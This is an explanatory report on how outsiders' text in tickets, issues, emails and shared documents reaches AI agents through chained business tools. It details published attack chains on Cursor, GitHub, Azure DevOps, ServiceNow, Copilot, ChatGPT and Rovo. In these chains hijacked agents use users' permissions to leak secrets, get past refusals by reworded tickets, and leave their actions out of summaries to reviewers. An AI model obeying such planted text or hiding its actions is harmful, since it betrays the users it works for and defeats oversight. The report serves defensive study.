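# Tracking untrusted data across chained business tools that feed AI agents

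## How outside text reaches an AI agent through business tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools in a loop. Companies connect agents to the programs they use for daily work, such as mailboxes, support desks, issue trackers, wikis and code repositories. Much of the text in those programs comes from people outside the company, such as a customer who emails support or a stranger who files a bug report. An agent that reads this text for an employee usually has that employee's permissions, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow. An outsider whose text reaches the agent may therefore be able to steer it.

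The problem grows when the text passes through several programs, because each copy can lose the record of who wrote it, and a customer's words may then look to the agent as if a colleague wrote them.

### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool-calling loop step by step. The application sends the model the conversation and a description of the available tools and their parameters. The model then produces either ordinary text or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments, for example to fetch one issue from a tracker. Only the application can run the tool, and it decides whether to do so. If it makes the call, it adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces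 a final answer instead of another request.

This design matters for security in two ways. First, every tool call passes through ordinary program code, which can refuse it. Second, whatever a tool returns stays in the conversation and can influence every later step. For example, a ticket the agent reads early in a task can still affect an email it drafts several calls later.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that exposes an outside system, such as a file store or a database. The host keeps the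 full conversation history, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another.

That separation protects one server from another, but their outputs still mix because the host gathers them all into the conversation that the model reads. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy there, so how well an agent keeps a stranger's bug report apart from a private file depends on how the host is built. Many people now build on this arrangement. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, a fourfold rise within the year, and more than 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's Claude models.

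### Instructions and data in one stream

Each message in an agent's conversation has a role that marks it as a standing instruction from the developer, a request from the user, a reply from the model or a result from a tool. Costa and colleagues explain that the application joins all the messages into a single string of text before each query. Training can teach a model to give more weight to some parts of that string than to others, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary the roles suggest between text the agent should obey and text it should only consult.

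SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, but its solution does not carry over to language models. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command that the database then runs. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's value to the database separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), hoped for a similar solution, an interface with one slot for instructions and others for data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

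The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later made the argument more fully in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C. He points out that a database processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Detecting suspicious text, training the model to prefer its real instructions and marking which passages are data are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. His argument concerns whether protection can be guaranteed, and it doesn't establish how rarely a well-trained model would follow injected instructions in practice.

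In Willison's 2022 examples of direct prompt injection, the attacker was the person typing into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim: somebody else hides instructions in data that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They noted that an attacker can either leave the text where a system will later retrieve it, such as on a web page, or email it to the target. Business tools allow both, and an attacker who sends the text directly needs only the target's address.

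Attacks have since come to involve more stages. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents using a scheme that divides an attack into seven stages, from first entry to final harm. In the abstract, they report at least 21 documented attacks that went through four or more stages, but in the introduction they report fifteen.

### One customer email, three hops

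A hop is a single transfer of text from one system, agent or session to the next. Hops are easiest to see when there is no attacker. Suppose a company answers customers in Zendesk, a support desk, and tracks engineering work in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker.

A customer finds that a page will not load and emails the support address. Zendesk turns the email into a ticket, which is the first hop. A support employee reads the ticket, recognises a bug and creates a Jira issue from a panel beside it. The panel has a button that, according to Zendesk's current guide, copies the ticket's subject and most recent comment into the issue. This second hop puts the customer's text in the engineering tracker. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to look into the open bugs. The agent requests the issue through Atlassian's MCP server, which lets AI agents read Jira issues and Confluence wiki pages on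 a user's behalf. The server returns the issue, and with this third hop the customer's text enters the agent's conversation.

The integration is meant for filing bugs from customer reports, so nobody has been careless here. The issue can even be created without the support employee. In a reply to customers who wanted to skip the manual step, a member of Zendesk's staff explained that an automatic rule can send Jira a web request that creates it. If a company sets this up, a stranger's text can reach a developer's agent without any person reading it.

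The author's identity is the first information lost as text moves between tools. Jira records a "reporter" for each issue. By default, the form fills in the Jira user whose email address matches the customer's, or the signed-in support employee if there is no match. Most customers have no account in their supplier's issue tracker, so the issue will usually name the employee as the reporter of text the customer wrote.

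Any warning about the author is also lost. Zendesk's *Ticket comments* lists flags that the support desk can set on a comment, including one for an author who was not signed in and one for a comment that may not be trustworthy. These flags are in the comment's metadata, not its text, and the copy button's description mentions only the subject and the comment. Zendesk does link the ticket to the issue and, by default, labels the issue as coming from support, although Jira attributes that label to whichever user opened the issue in a browser. A developer who knows the convention can follow the link back to the customer, but neither the link nor the label shows which sentences in the issue the customer wrote.

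Other products also lose the record of who wrote the original text. Atlassian's separate Sync feature creates issues from an external site. According to Atlassian's *How to change the Reporter for a JSM*, it lists the account used to set up the connection as the reporter of every new issue. Microsoft added an "External" tag to Outlook to help people recognise messages from outside their organisation, but Office 365 for IT Pros (2021), a guide for administrators, pointed out that the tag does not appear once a colleague has forwarded the message.

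An integration can preserve authorship when it copies text between tools, if its designers choose to. YouTrack, an issue tracker from the software company JetBrains, also imports Zendesk tickets. JetBrains' *Integration with Zendesk* describes how YouTrack keeps the original requester as the reporter, creates an account for that person if none exists, and shows the original ticket's number with a link to it. But the preserved authorship is a field for people to read, and it protects an agent only if the agent's host acts on it.

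As a customer's message moves from the support desk into the agent's conversation, the record of who wrote it fades, and the message comes within reach of tools that work with the developer's access. In the support desk, the customer could do little more than write to the company and wait for an answer. Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* states that every action through its MCP server respects the authenticated user's existing permissions, and warns that a connected program can act across Atlassian's products with those permissions. This rule keeps the agent from doing more than the developer could do, but it does not show whether a request came from the developer or from a line in a bug report. In a separate note to customers, Atlassian acknowledges that a model can mistake a malicious command in a document or web page for a legitimate command from its user. Researchers have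 attacked the coding tool Cursor through Zendesk and Jira.

### Sources, sinks and the confused deputy

Security engineers describe such a path by its source, where data enters the agent's view, and its sink, the tool call through which the data can do harm or leave. In the example, the source is the call that reads the Jira issue. The sinks depend on what else the developer has connected, such as tools for sending an email, requesting a web address or changing code. A less obvious sink is the link between Jira and Zendesk, which works in both directions. When someone in Jira adds a public comment to a linked ticket, Zendesk emails it to the customer. An issue tracker that looks purely internal can therefore let data both into and out of the company, and an administrator who only lists the agent's tools may not notice either route.

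This kind of failure has an older name, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection in these terms. He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that it will sometimes fail and limit the consequences. Chu (2026) covered 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every surveyed attack on the tool-execution layer to one cause, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion" and which closely resembles the confused deputy. A single author sorted the papers, so the uniformity may partly reflect how that person classified them.

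Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test for the risk of data theft. He names three properties that together let an attacker steal information through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He considers an agent with all three unsafe, whatever filter its vendor has added. He blames MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different makers, since tools that are reasonable alone may complete the trifecta when combined. An agent can leak data just by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click.

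The developer's agent in the example meets the first two conditions once it can read both private code and customer-written issues, so preventing data theft depends on denying it the third, a way to send data out. The trifecta does not cover sabotage, however. Even without a way to send data out, an agent that reads untrusted text can do damage if it has a single tool that can delete records or alter code.

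Three more terms come from older work on computer security. Integrity concerns who could have written or influenced a piece of data, and confidentiality concerns who may read it. Taint is the mark that data carries from its origin and passes on to whatever a program derives from it. Data can pose a confidentiality risk without an integrity risk, or the reverse. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns confidential but trusted text, while a search of the public web returns public but untrusted text. A support ticket often poses both risks, since anyone can write one and it may contain a customer's account details.

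### Where a defence can sit

Developers can defend an agent in four ways. First, they can train the model to ignore instructions in outside data, or screen what it reads for such instructions. Second, they can restrict the agent's permissions, so that a hijacked agent has access to little data and no way to send it out. Third, they can attach integrity and confidentiality labels to data, copy those labels to everything derived from it, and have ordinary code check them before each tool call. Fourth, they can have the agent fix its plan from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside data, so that the data cannot change which tools run.

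## Published attack chains that begin with a ticket or an issue

Since May 2025, researchers have published at least six demonstrations in which text in a ticket, issue or code review steers an AI agent working for someone with more access than the text's author. In January 2026, an unknown person used the same kind of attack against Cline, a coding tool with millions of installations, and probably stole its software publishing credentials that way.

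### From the support address to the developer's editor

The security company Zenity describes an attack on Cursor in its Zenity Labs post *AgentFlayer*. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can read Jira through an MCP server. A customer's email can become a Zendesk ticket, which many companies copy into Jira automatically. The post suggests this route as the way an outsider would get the attack text into Jira, but the researcher's own tests started from the Jira ticket.

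The attack starts when a developer asks Cursor for help with the ticket. Cursor can use the access the developer has granted it, which covers the code repository and sometimes files elsewhere on the computer. The attack depends on auto-run mode, in which Cursor makes tool calls without waiting for approval. The post calls this a "0click" attack because the developer does not have to open a link or approve anything, although someone still has to give Cursor the ticket.

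When the ticket openly asked for secrets in the repository, Cursor refused and cited good security practice. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor searched the repository, found an access token and leaked it. The researcher used two sinks: a comment on the Jira ticket, which a two-way link with Zendesk could carry back to the outsider, and a web request to an address the attacker controlled.

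A further test targeted cloud credentials outside the repository. The researcher put dummy credentials on the computer and turned on Cursor's protection for external files, but the agent still read them. Cursor refused several versions of the ticket before one succeeded, and the agent then found the credentials and prepared to send them out. The researcher had turned off auto-run for this step as a precaution, so the final call waited for approval and the credentials were not sent.

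Zenity Labs doesn't say how many attempts were made, so the tests show that a persistent attacker can get past the model's refusals, but not how often attempts succeed. An outsider may lose very little from a failed attempt, since each one is only another email to support.

Zenity told Cursor about the problem on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor's team replied that it was a "known issue". They advised users to connect only to MCP servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files in a settings file that keeps the agent away from them. The advice about trusted content is hard to follow here because Jira looks like an internal system.

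### Tickets that carry the data back out

If an agent can reply to an attacker's own ticket, the attacker can get data out through the reply, without a web request or an email. Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service desk, has a portal where customers file requests, which support staff handle inside the company's Jira. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the network security company Cato Networks, demonstrated an attack through such a request in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

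In their demonstration, a support engineer processes the request with Claude Sonnet, which reaches Jira through Atlassian's MCP server. There is only one hop, from the ticket to the agent. The agent uses the engineer's permissions to read internal data that the customer isn't allowed to see, then writes it into the ticket, where the customer can read it. The attacker never connects to the MCP server. The engineer only has to use the agent on the ticket, and Waizel and colleagues note that a bot or an automatic integration could take the engineer's place.

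The ticket is both the source and the sink here. Even without tools for browsing the web or sending email, this agent could still communicate with outsiders, because a service desk has to reply to them. Cato recommends a rule that blocks or flags any call to create, add or edit something through a remote MCP server. Blocking those calls would close the route, but it would also stop the agent from answering customers. Neither Cato's post nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reports a reply from Atlassian.

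Waizel and colleagues also describe an attack chain that they did not carry out, in which the harm happens inside the company. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request. When a product manager uses an agent to answer the request, the agent posts a comment containing a link on every open Jira issue. An employee later mistakes the comment for routine internal correspondence and follows the link, and malware reaches their computer. The agent never sends data out of the company, so a company that watched only for data theft would miss the attack.

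In July 2025, the AI security firm General Analysis described a similar write-back, this time in a Supabase database. Supabase is a database service that many small developers build their applications on. Willison recounts the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An application keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, and a developer asks Cursor to list the latest ones. The agent reads them through Supabase's MCP server, and one ticket contains an attacker's instructions.

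Databases of this kind can use row-level security to limit which rows of a table each user may see, but the agent connects with a role that is exempt from those limits. It can therefore read a private table of access tokens for other services and insert the contents as a new message in the attacker's ticket. Willison observes that most attacks of this type depend on users combining several MCP servers, while Supabase's server alone provided all three parts of his lethal trifecta. He adds that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket.

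Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way and denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, but it conceded that the server ran with higher privileges in this demonstration. The dispute is mostly about wording. The row-level security rules still restricted ordinary users but did not restrict the agent, because they did not cover its role.

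The Supabase post's author at first wanted to dispute the demonstration's setup, because he thought a professional security team would never give an agent this access to live customer data. He then accepted that many people who build software with AI have no security team and no separate test database. Supabase has since announced further safeguards, including narrower access tokens.

### From one project into another

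On a code-hosting site, one person often has access to many projects, and outsiders can write to some of them. On GitHub, anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how such an issue can expose the same owner's private repositories.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones, connected Claude Desktop to it through GitHub's MCP server, and planted an issue in the public repository. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, the model, Claude 4 Opus, read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The exposed information included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to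 South America. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private material because it worked through the user's own account.

The attack was possible because the owner had earlier waived confirmation for tool calls and then made an ordinary request to look at issues. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many users select "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

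Invariant Labs attributes the problem to how the whole agent system fits together. The server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) introduced a partial safeguard, which scans tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. The scan can stop an agent from pasting a credential into a public page. It would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad that leaked in the demonstration, because neither is a credential.

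On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security reported a similar crossing in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and automating software releases. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security vendor Secure.com, recounts the work of Manifold's researcher Francisco Rosales. The attacker, a contributor with access to one project, opens a pull request there. The web page does not display some of the text in the pull request's description, but Microsoft's MCP server returns all of it to an agent.

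A reviewer, who typically has access to many projects, asks an agent to review the change. In Rosales's test, the agent used the reviewer's credentials to start a release process in a project the attacker could not access. It also opened a confidential wiki page and posted the contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. The agent left all of this out of its summary for the reviewer. Rosales got the same result with both Microsoft's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also attributes the agent's access to the developer's permissions. The attack can also disrupt a business without any data leaving it, by triggering an unwanted software release.

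Microsoft had already given the server a defence called spotlighting, which wraps outside text in markers meant to make the model treat it as data. According to *Invisible Ink*, the markers covered wiki pages and the output of automated builds but not pull request descriptions, so the attacker's text reached the agent unmarked. Microsoft's security team acknowledged the report and began to assess it, but had released no fix by 22 July. Rosales's test does not show whether the markers would have helped.

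### An agent that recruits a stronger one

ServiceNow sells a platform on which employees report computer problems and request services. The platform's AI agents can find one another and share work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures business software, showed that an attacker could exploit this by planting a ticket.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and summarises incident tickets and another that can read, create and change records. By default, ServiceNow groups agents that a company deploys in the same place into one team and lets them discover each other. When an agent cannot finish a task, a coordinating program looks for another agent in the team that can.

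The attacker in the test had an ordinary account that could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack therefore requires more access than one that any stranger can start by email, although large companies give out many such accounts. Costello planted instructions in a ticket from that account. When an administrator later had the summarising agent process it, the platform brought in the agent for managing records, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. As the owner of that ticket, the attacker could read the stolen text.

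Both agents had the administrator's privileges because ServiceNow's agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation. Costello's agents ran their tools autonomously, so the administrator approved none of the steps. ServiceNow's built-in protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give the attacker's account administrator privileges and, on a system that could send mail, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

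The summarising agent could in effect do anything the other agents on its team could do, but a security reviewer who examined it alone would have found little to worry about. The extra hop also moves the instructions further from their author, because the stronger agent receives the task from the platform and not from a ticket. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended these behaviours and updated its documentation to explain them more clearly.

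### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude-based agent to sort and answer new issues in Cline's public GitHub repository. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands on the machine GitHub provides for automated jobs. Unlike in the six demonstrations, the attacker did not have to wait for somebody to ask the agent to do something.

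The agent could only read the repository and write to issues, but GitHub lets the automated jobs on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of files that they reuse to save time. Another of Cline's jobs, which published a test version of the software every night, took files from that cache and held the publishing credentials. An issue could lead the agent to run an attacker's program, which could put altered files in the cache. The nightly job would later use those files and expose its credentials.

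The security researcher Adnan Khan found this attack path and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) adds that the credentials for the nightly version could also publish the regular one. Only the first step, from the issue to the agent, depends on a language model. The later steps exploit weaknesses in software publishing that specialists already knew about, and Khan argues that the danger is how easily the agent lets an attacker in.

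Khan wrote to Cline three more times over the next five weeks and got no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But the maintainers deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript software, so the exposed token still worked.

On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security firm StepSecurity put downloads of the unauthorised version at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline says on its website that the versions that run inside code editors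 were not affected.

The evidence linking an issue to the stolen token is good but indirect. Cline confirms the weakness, the exposed token and the unauthorised release. Khan noticed unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that suggested cache tampering, but he wrote that he could not be sure the attacker had come in through the triage agent. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January, with instructions for the agent in its title, and closed it about five minutes later. Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole the credentials.

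Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository, but that copy was public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the method there. He suspects the attacker was a bug hunter trying to prove a point, because the added software was legitimate and the same account had probed a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for security testers. Whatever the motive, whoever held the token could have sent any program to the people who installed Cline's command-line tool during those eight hours.

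Cline later told Khan that its response to his first report had been unacceptable. It also said he had been right to warn that it might not have replaced every credential.

Microsoft (2026) reports similar injection attempts by other attackers in public repositories whose automated jobs use agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an issue led an agent to propose a change to a documentation website. The change would have stolen visitors' login sessions if a maintainer had accepted it. The repository was a copy of a large project's, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

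While investigating these attempts, Microsoft found a flaw in the component that Cline had used to run Claude on GitHub. The component isolated the agent's commands, but not its file reads, from the job's secrets, so planted text could get the agent to read those secrets. Microsoft told Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May.

### Valid permissions and unmarked authors

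Anthropic could fix that flaw with an ordinary software update because a protection had a gap in it. Most of the other chains have no comparable gap to fix. GitHub let an account owner's agent read the owner's private repositories, and Azure DevOps let a reviewer's agent read a wiki page that the reviewer could open. ServiceNow followed its rules both when it denied the attacker access to the restricted ticket and when it showed the ticket to an agent with an administrator's rights. In each case, the last system in the chain confirmed that the account had permission to perform the action.

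This helps explain the vendors' replies. Cursor already knew of the problem and ServiceNow had designed its agents to work that way, while Supabase maintained that its database rules had held. The vendors mostly responded with warnings, safer settings and advice, and left customers to decide what an agent should be able to access. Cato Networks, Invariant Labs and AppOmni all recommend their own products in their posts describing the attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about how common they say the danger is. This commercial interest casts less doubt on the demonstrations, which the vendors have largely accepted.

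Human approval stopped one of these attacks, in the Cursor test where the researcher had turned off auto-run. This safeguard is fragile because people tire of approving routine calls. Supabase recommends keeping manual approval on, but also warns of this fatigue.

The agents also had no usable record of who had written the text. On the path through Zendesk and Jira, the author's identity can be lost before the agent reads anything. GitHub usually preserves the name, and the prompt that Khan reproduces from Cline's triage agent included the username of whoever had opened the issue. But the username was only text in the prompt, alongside the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue title, and no program used it to decide which commands the agent could run.

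## Published attack chains that begin with an email or a document

In most of the attack chains that used tickets, someone had to direct the agent to the attacker's text, for instance by asking it to look at a bug report. Office assistants, by contrast, find much of what they read by searching an employee's mailbox and shared files for anything relevant to the employee's question. An outsider can therefore get a message into one of those places and wait for a question that leads the assistant to retrieve it. Researchers have used emails and documents to extract private data through assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian. Criminals have begun to put instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, but there is little evidence so far that any assistant has followed them.

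### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and passing what it finds to a language model. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can send them an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) shows how an outsider could use such an email to steal company data. Ravia's team, then called Aim Labs and part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw.

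The outsider's email contains instructions for the model. They have no effect until the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email appears to cover. Copilot then retrieves the email together with internal material, and the model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request sends the information to a server the outsider controls.

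The attacker's text goes first to the employee's mailbox and then into the conversation with Copilot. Copilot searches with the employee's access, and the attacker could take anything in the conversation, including earlier messages and the files Copilot had fetched.

Like the attack on Cursor, this one is "zero-click", and the victim doesn't have to open the email. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Ravia acknowledges that Copilot would seldom retrieve an email on a single subject, but it retrieved his team's test email for questions on various topics.

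The attack got past several safeguards that Microsoft had put in place. A classifier screens text for injected instructions before the model reads it. A filter removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limits the addresses from which the page can load images. The attack sent the stolen data out through a Microsoft service that this rule allowed. Copilot also normally names the documents behind an answer, but the attacker could get it to leave out the email. Ravia thinks that classifiers struggle because injected instructions can take so many forms and good training examples are scarce.

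An "LLM scope violation" is a form of the confused deputy problem in which text from outside leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both assessments describe an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the user.

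Aim Labs found and reported the flaw in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Information Security Buzz dates Microsoft's fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to stop the attack before then. Microsoft reported that nobody had used the flaw against customers.

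Most of EchoLeak's attack path was already familiar. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email led the assistant to search the inbox and hide the results in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Its main advance was that the browser made the request without a click.

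ShadowLeak was an attack on the Deep Research feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can search the web and, if the user connects it, a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how an email with hidden instructions led the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit an attacker's web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers and didn't need the victim's browser, so the browser and the monitoring software on the company's computers might have recorded nothing. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August.

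### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team went back to Copilot the following summer. Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click chains in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026.

All three attacks start as EchoLeak did, with an email that the victim never opens and an ordinary question that leads Copilot to retrieve it. They differ in how the data gets out. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) links the new routes to Copilot's growing abilities, which now include writing files and running code.

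One chain again used an image in Copilot's answer, with confidential data in the image's address. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it from the attacker's server, which sent the data to that server.

In another chain, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it, and saved the file in the company's online storage. Microsoft's background processing later followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Russian for "You don't even have to open the email"), reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A person watching every step of the chat would therefore not have seen the data leave.

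The remaining chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an environment that Microsoft's documentation says allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke that isolation, and the program sent the data directly to an outside server. The same interpreter is available to agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those products.

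Antipov adds that the researchers used AI agents to find the weak points. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Zenity's researcher had got past Cursor's refusals by rewording a ticket himself, and automating this kind of repeated attempt takes much less effort.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, all on its own servers. Its protections against injected instructions had blocked none of the three chains. Faisal quotes Cato as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Microsoft did fix the flaws.

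ReLeak is Cato's name for attacks that its own researchers built. Antipov reports that on the day of publication Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* mentions no known thefts. This evidence does not support the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which describes ReLeak as a campaign that "looks to steal data from victims". A real attack might have been hard to notice, however, because in two of the chains the data left through Microsoft's own servers, where a customer's security team could not see it.

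### Shared and uploaded documents

An outsider's text can reach an agent through a document instead of an email. ChatGPT's connectors link it to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Microsoft 365. In 2025 Zenity, which also gave the Cursor demonstration, showed an attack on this feature that used a Google document with hidden instructions. The attacker only has to share the document to put it in the victim's Drive, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

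The user then asks ChatGPT for something ordinary, such as a summary of a recent meeting. While looking for material, ChatGPT reads the shared document, abandons the summary and searches the user's files for API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach other services. It then sends the keys to an outside server. The attack depends on the user's access, because the attacker can add a document to the Drive but cannot read the others in it. The Decoder gives no date for a fix.

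At the same conference, Zenity showed an attack that altered company data. An outside attacker planted records in a company's Salesforce system, where sales staff keep customer details. When a salesperson asked Salesforce's Einstein assistant for the latest cases, it read the planted records and replaced customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. Future messages to those customers would have gone to the attacker first. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

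Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across Jira, Confluence and the company's other products. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by PromptArmor on 5 August 2026, describes an attack that starts with an uploaded file. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI features in companies' software.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a guide to managing a work backlog and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence with the user's access, as the task requires. It then adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address the attacker controls and opens that address without asking for approval. The attacker reads the stolen text in the server's log. If the user returns to the chat, they see the suggested ticket changes and no sign of the theft.

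This attack needs more help from the victim than the Copilot chains do, because the user has to supply the file. PromptArmor says the instructions could instead arrive in a support ticket or through a connected outside service. The attack could also take data from any service the user had connected to Rovo.

Atlassian lets a company turn off web search for Rovo, but the attack worked even with search turned off because Rovo still had the tool that opens web addresses. An administrator could easily have thought that turning off search also stopped data from leaving. Rovo also displays images from web addresses in its answers, which PromptArmor identifies as a second possible way for data to leave.

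PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the company two days later and assigned a case number. PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, received no further answer and published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable.

### Text that arrives as the user's own words

The security company Varonis found another way to attack Rovo and named it RovoBlast. A link loaded the attacker's text into the user's own chat box.

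This makes the text harder to identify as untrusted. An email or an uploaded file reaches the model as material for the task, and the application can record that it came from outside, whereas text in the chat box reaches the model in the role reserved for the user. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents does not help here, because these instructions look exactly like a request from the user. Marking every email and document as untrusted would not help either, and designs that label data usually assume that the user's messages are trustworthy.

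The mistake in RovoBlast happens when the application treats the contents of a link as something the user wrote. This is earlier than in an indirect prompt injection, so RovoBlast is not one in the usual sense, although the user is the victim in both cases. Ordinary program code can prevent the mistake, for example by refusing to take chat text from links or by making the user confirm it.

Varonis also found SearchLeak, a link-based attack on Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how it combined three flaws to take emails, calendar entries and files through Copilot's search feature for businesses. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own web address, so checking where the link led would have offered little protection. The attack sent the data out through Bing, and the ReLeak researchers later found a similar route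 that needed no click.

### What real attackers have done

Instructions for an AI agent in an email or on a web page show that somebody tried to influence it. The attempt causes harm only if an agent reads the text, follows it, and can do damage through a tool or through a person who reads its output. The Cline compromise, which began with a GitHub issue, has the best evidence for all of these steps. The evidence for emails and web pages mostly shows attempts.

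In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign in which each email contained both a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the lure was a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The hidden text was there in case the reader overlooked the email, since it could make an assistant that summarises the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent.

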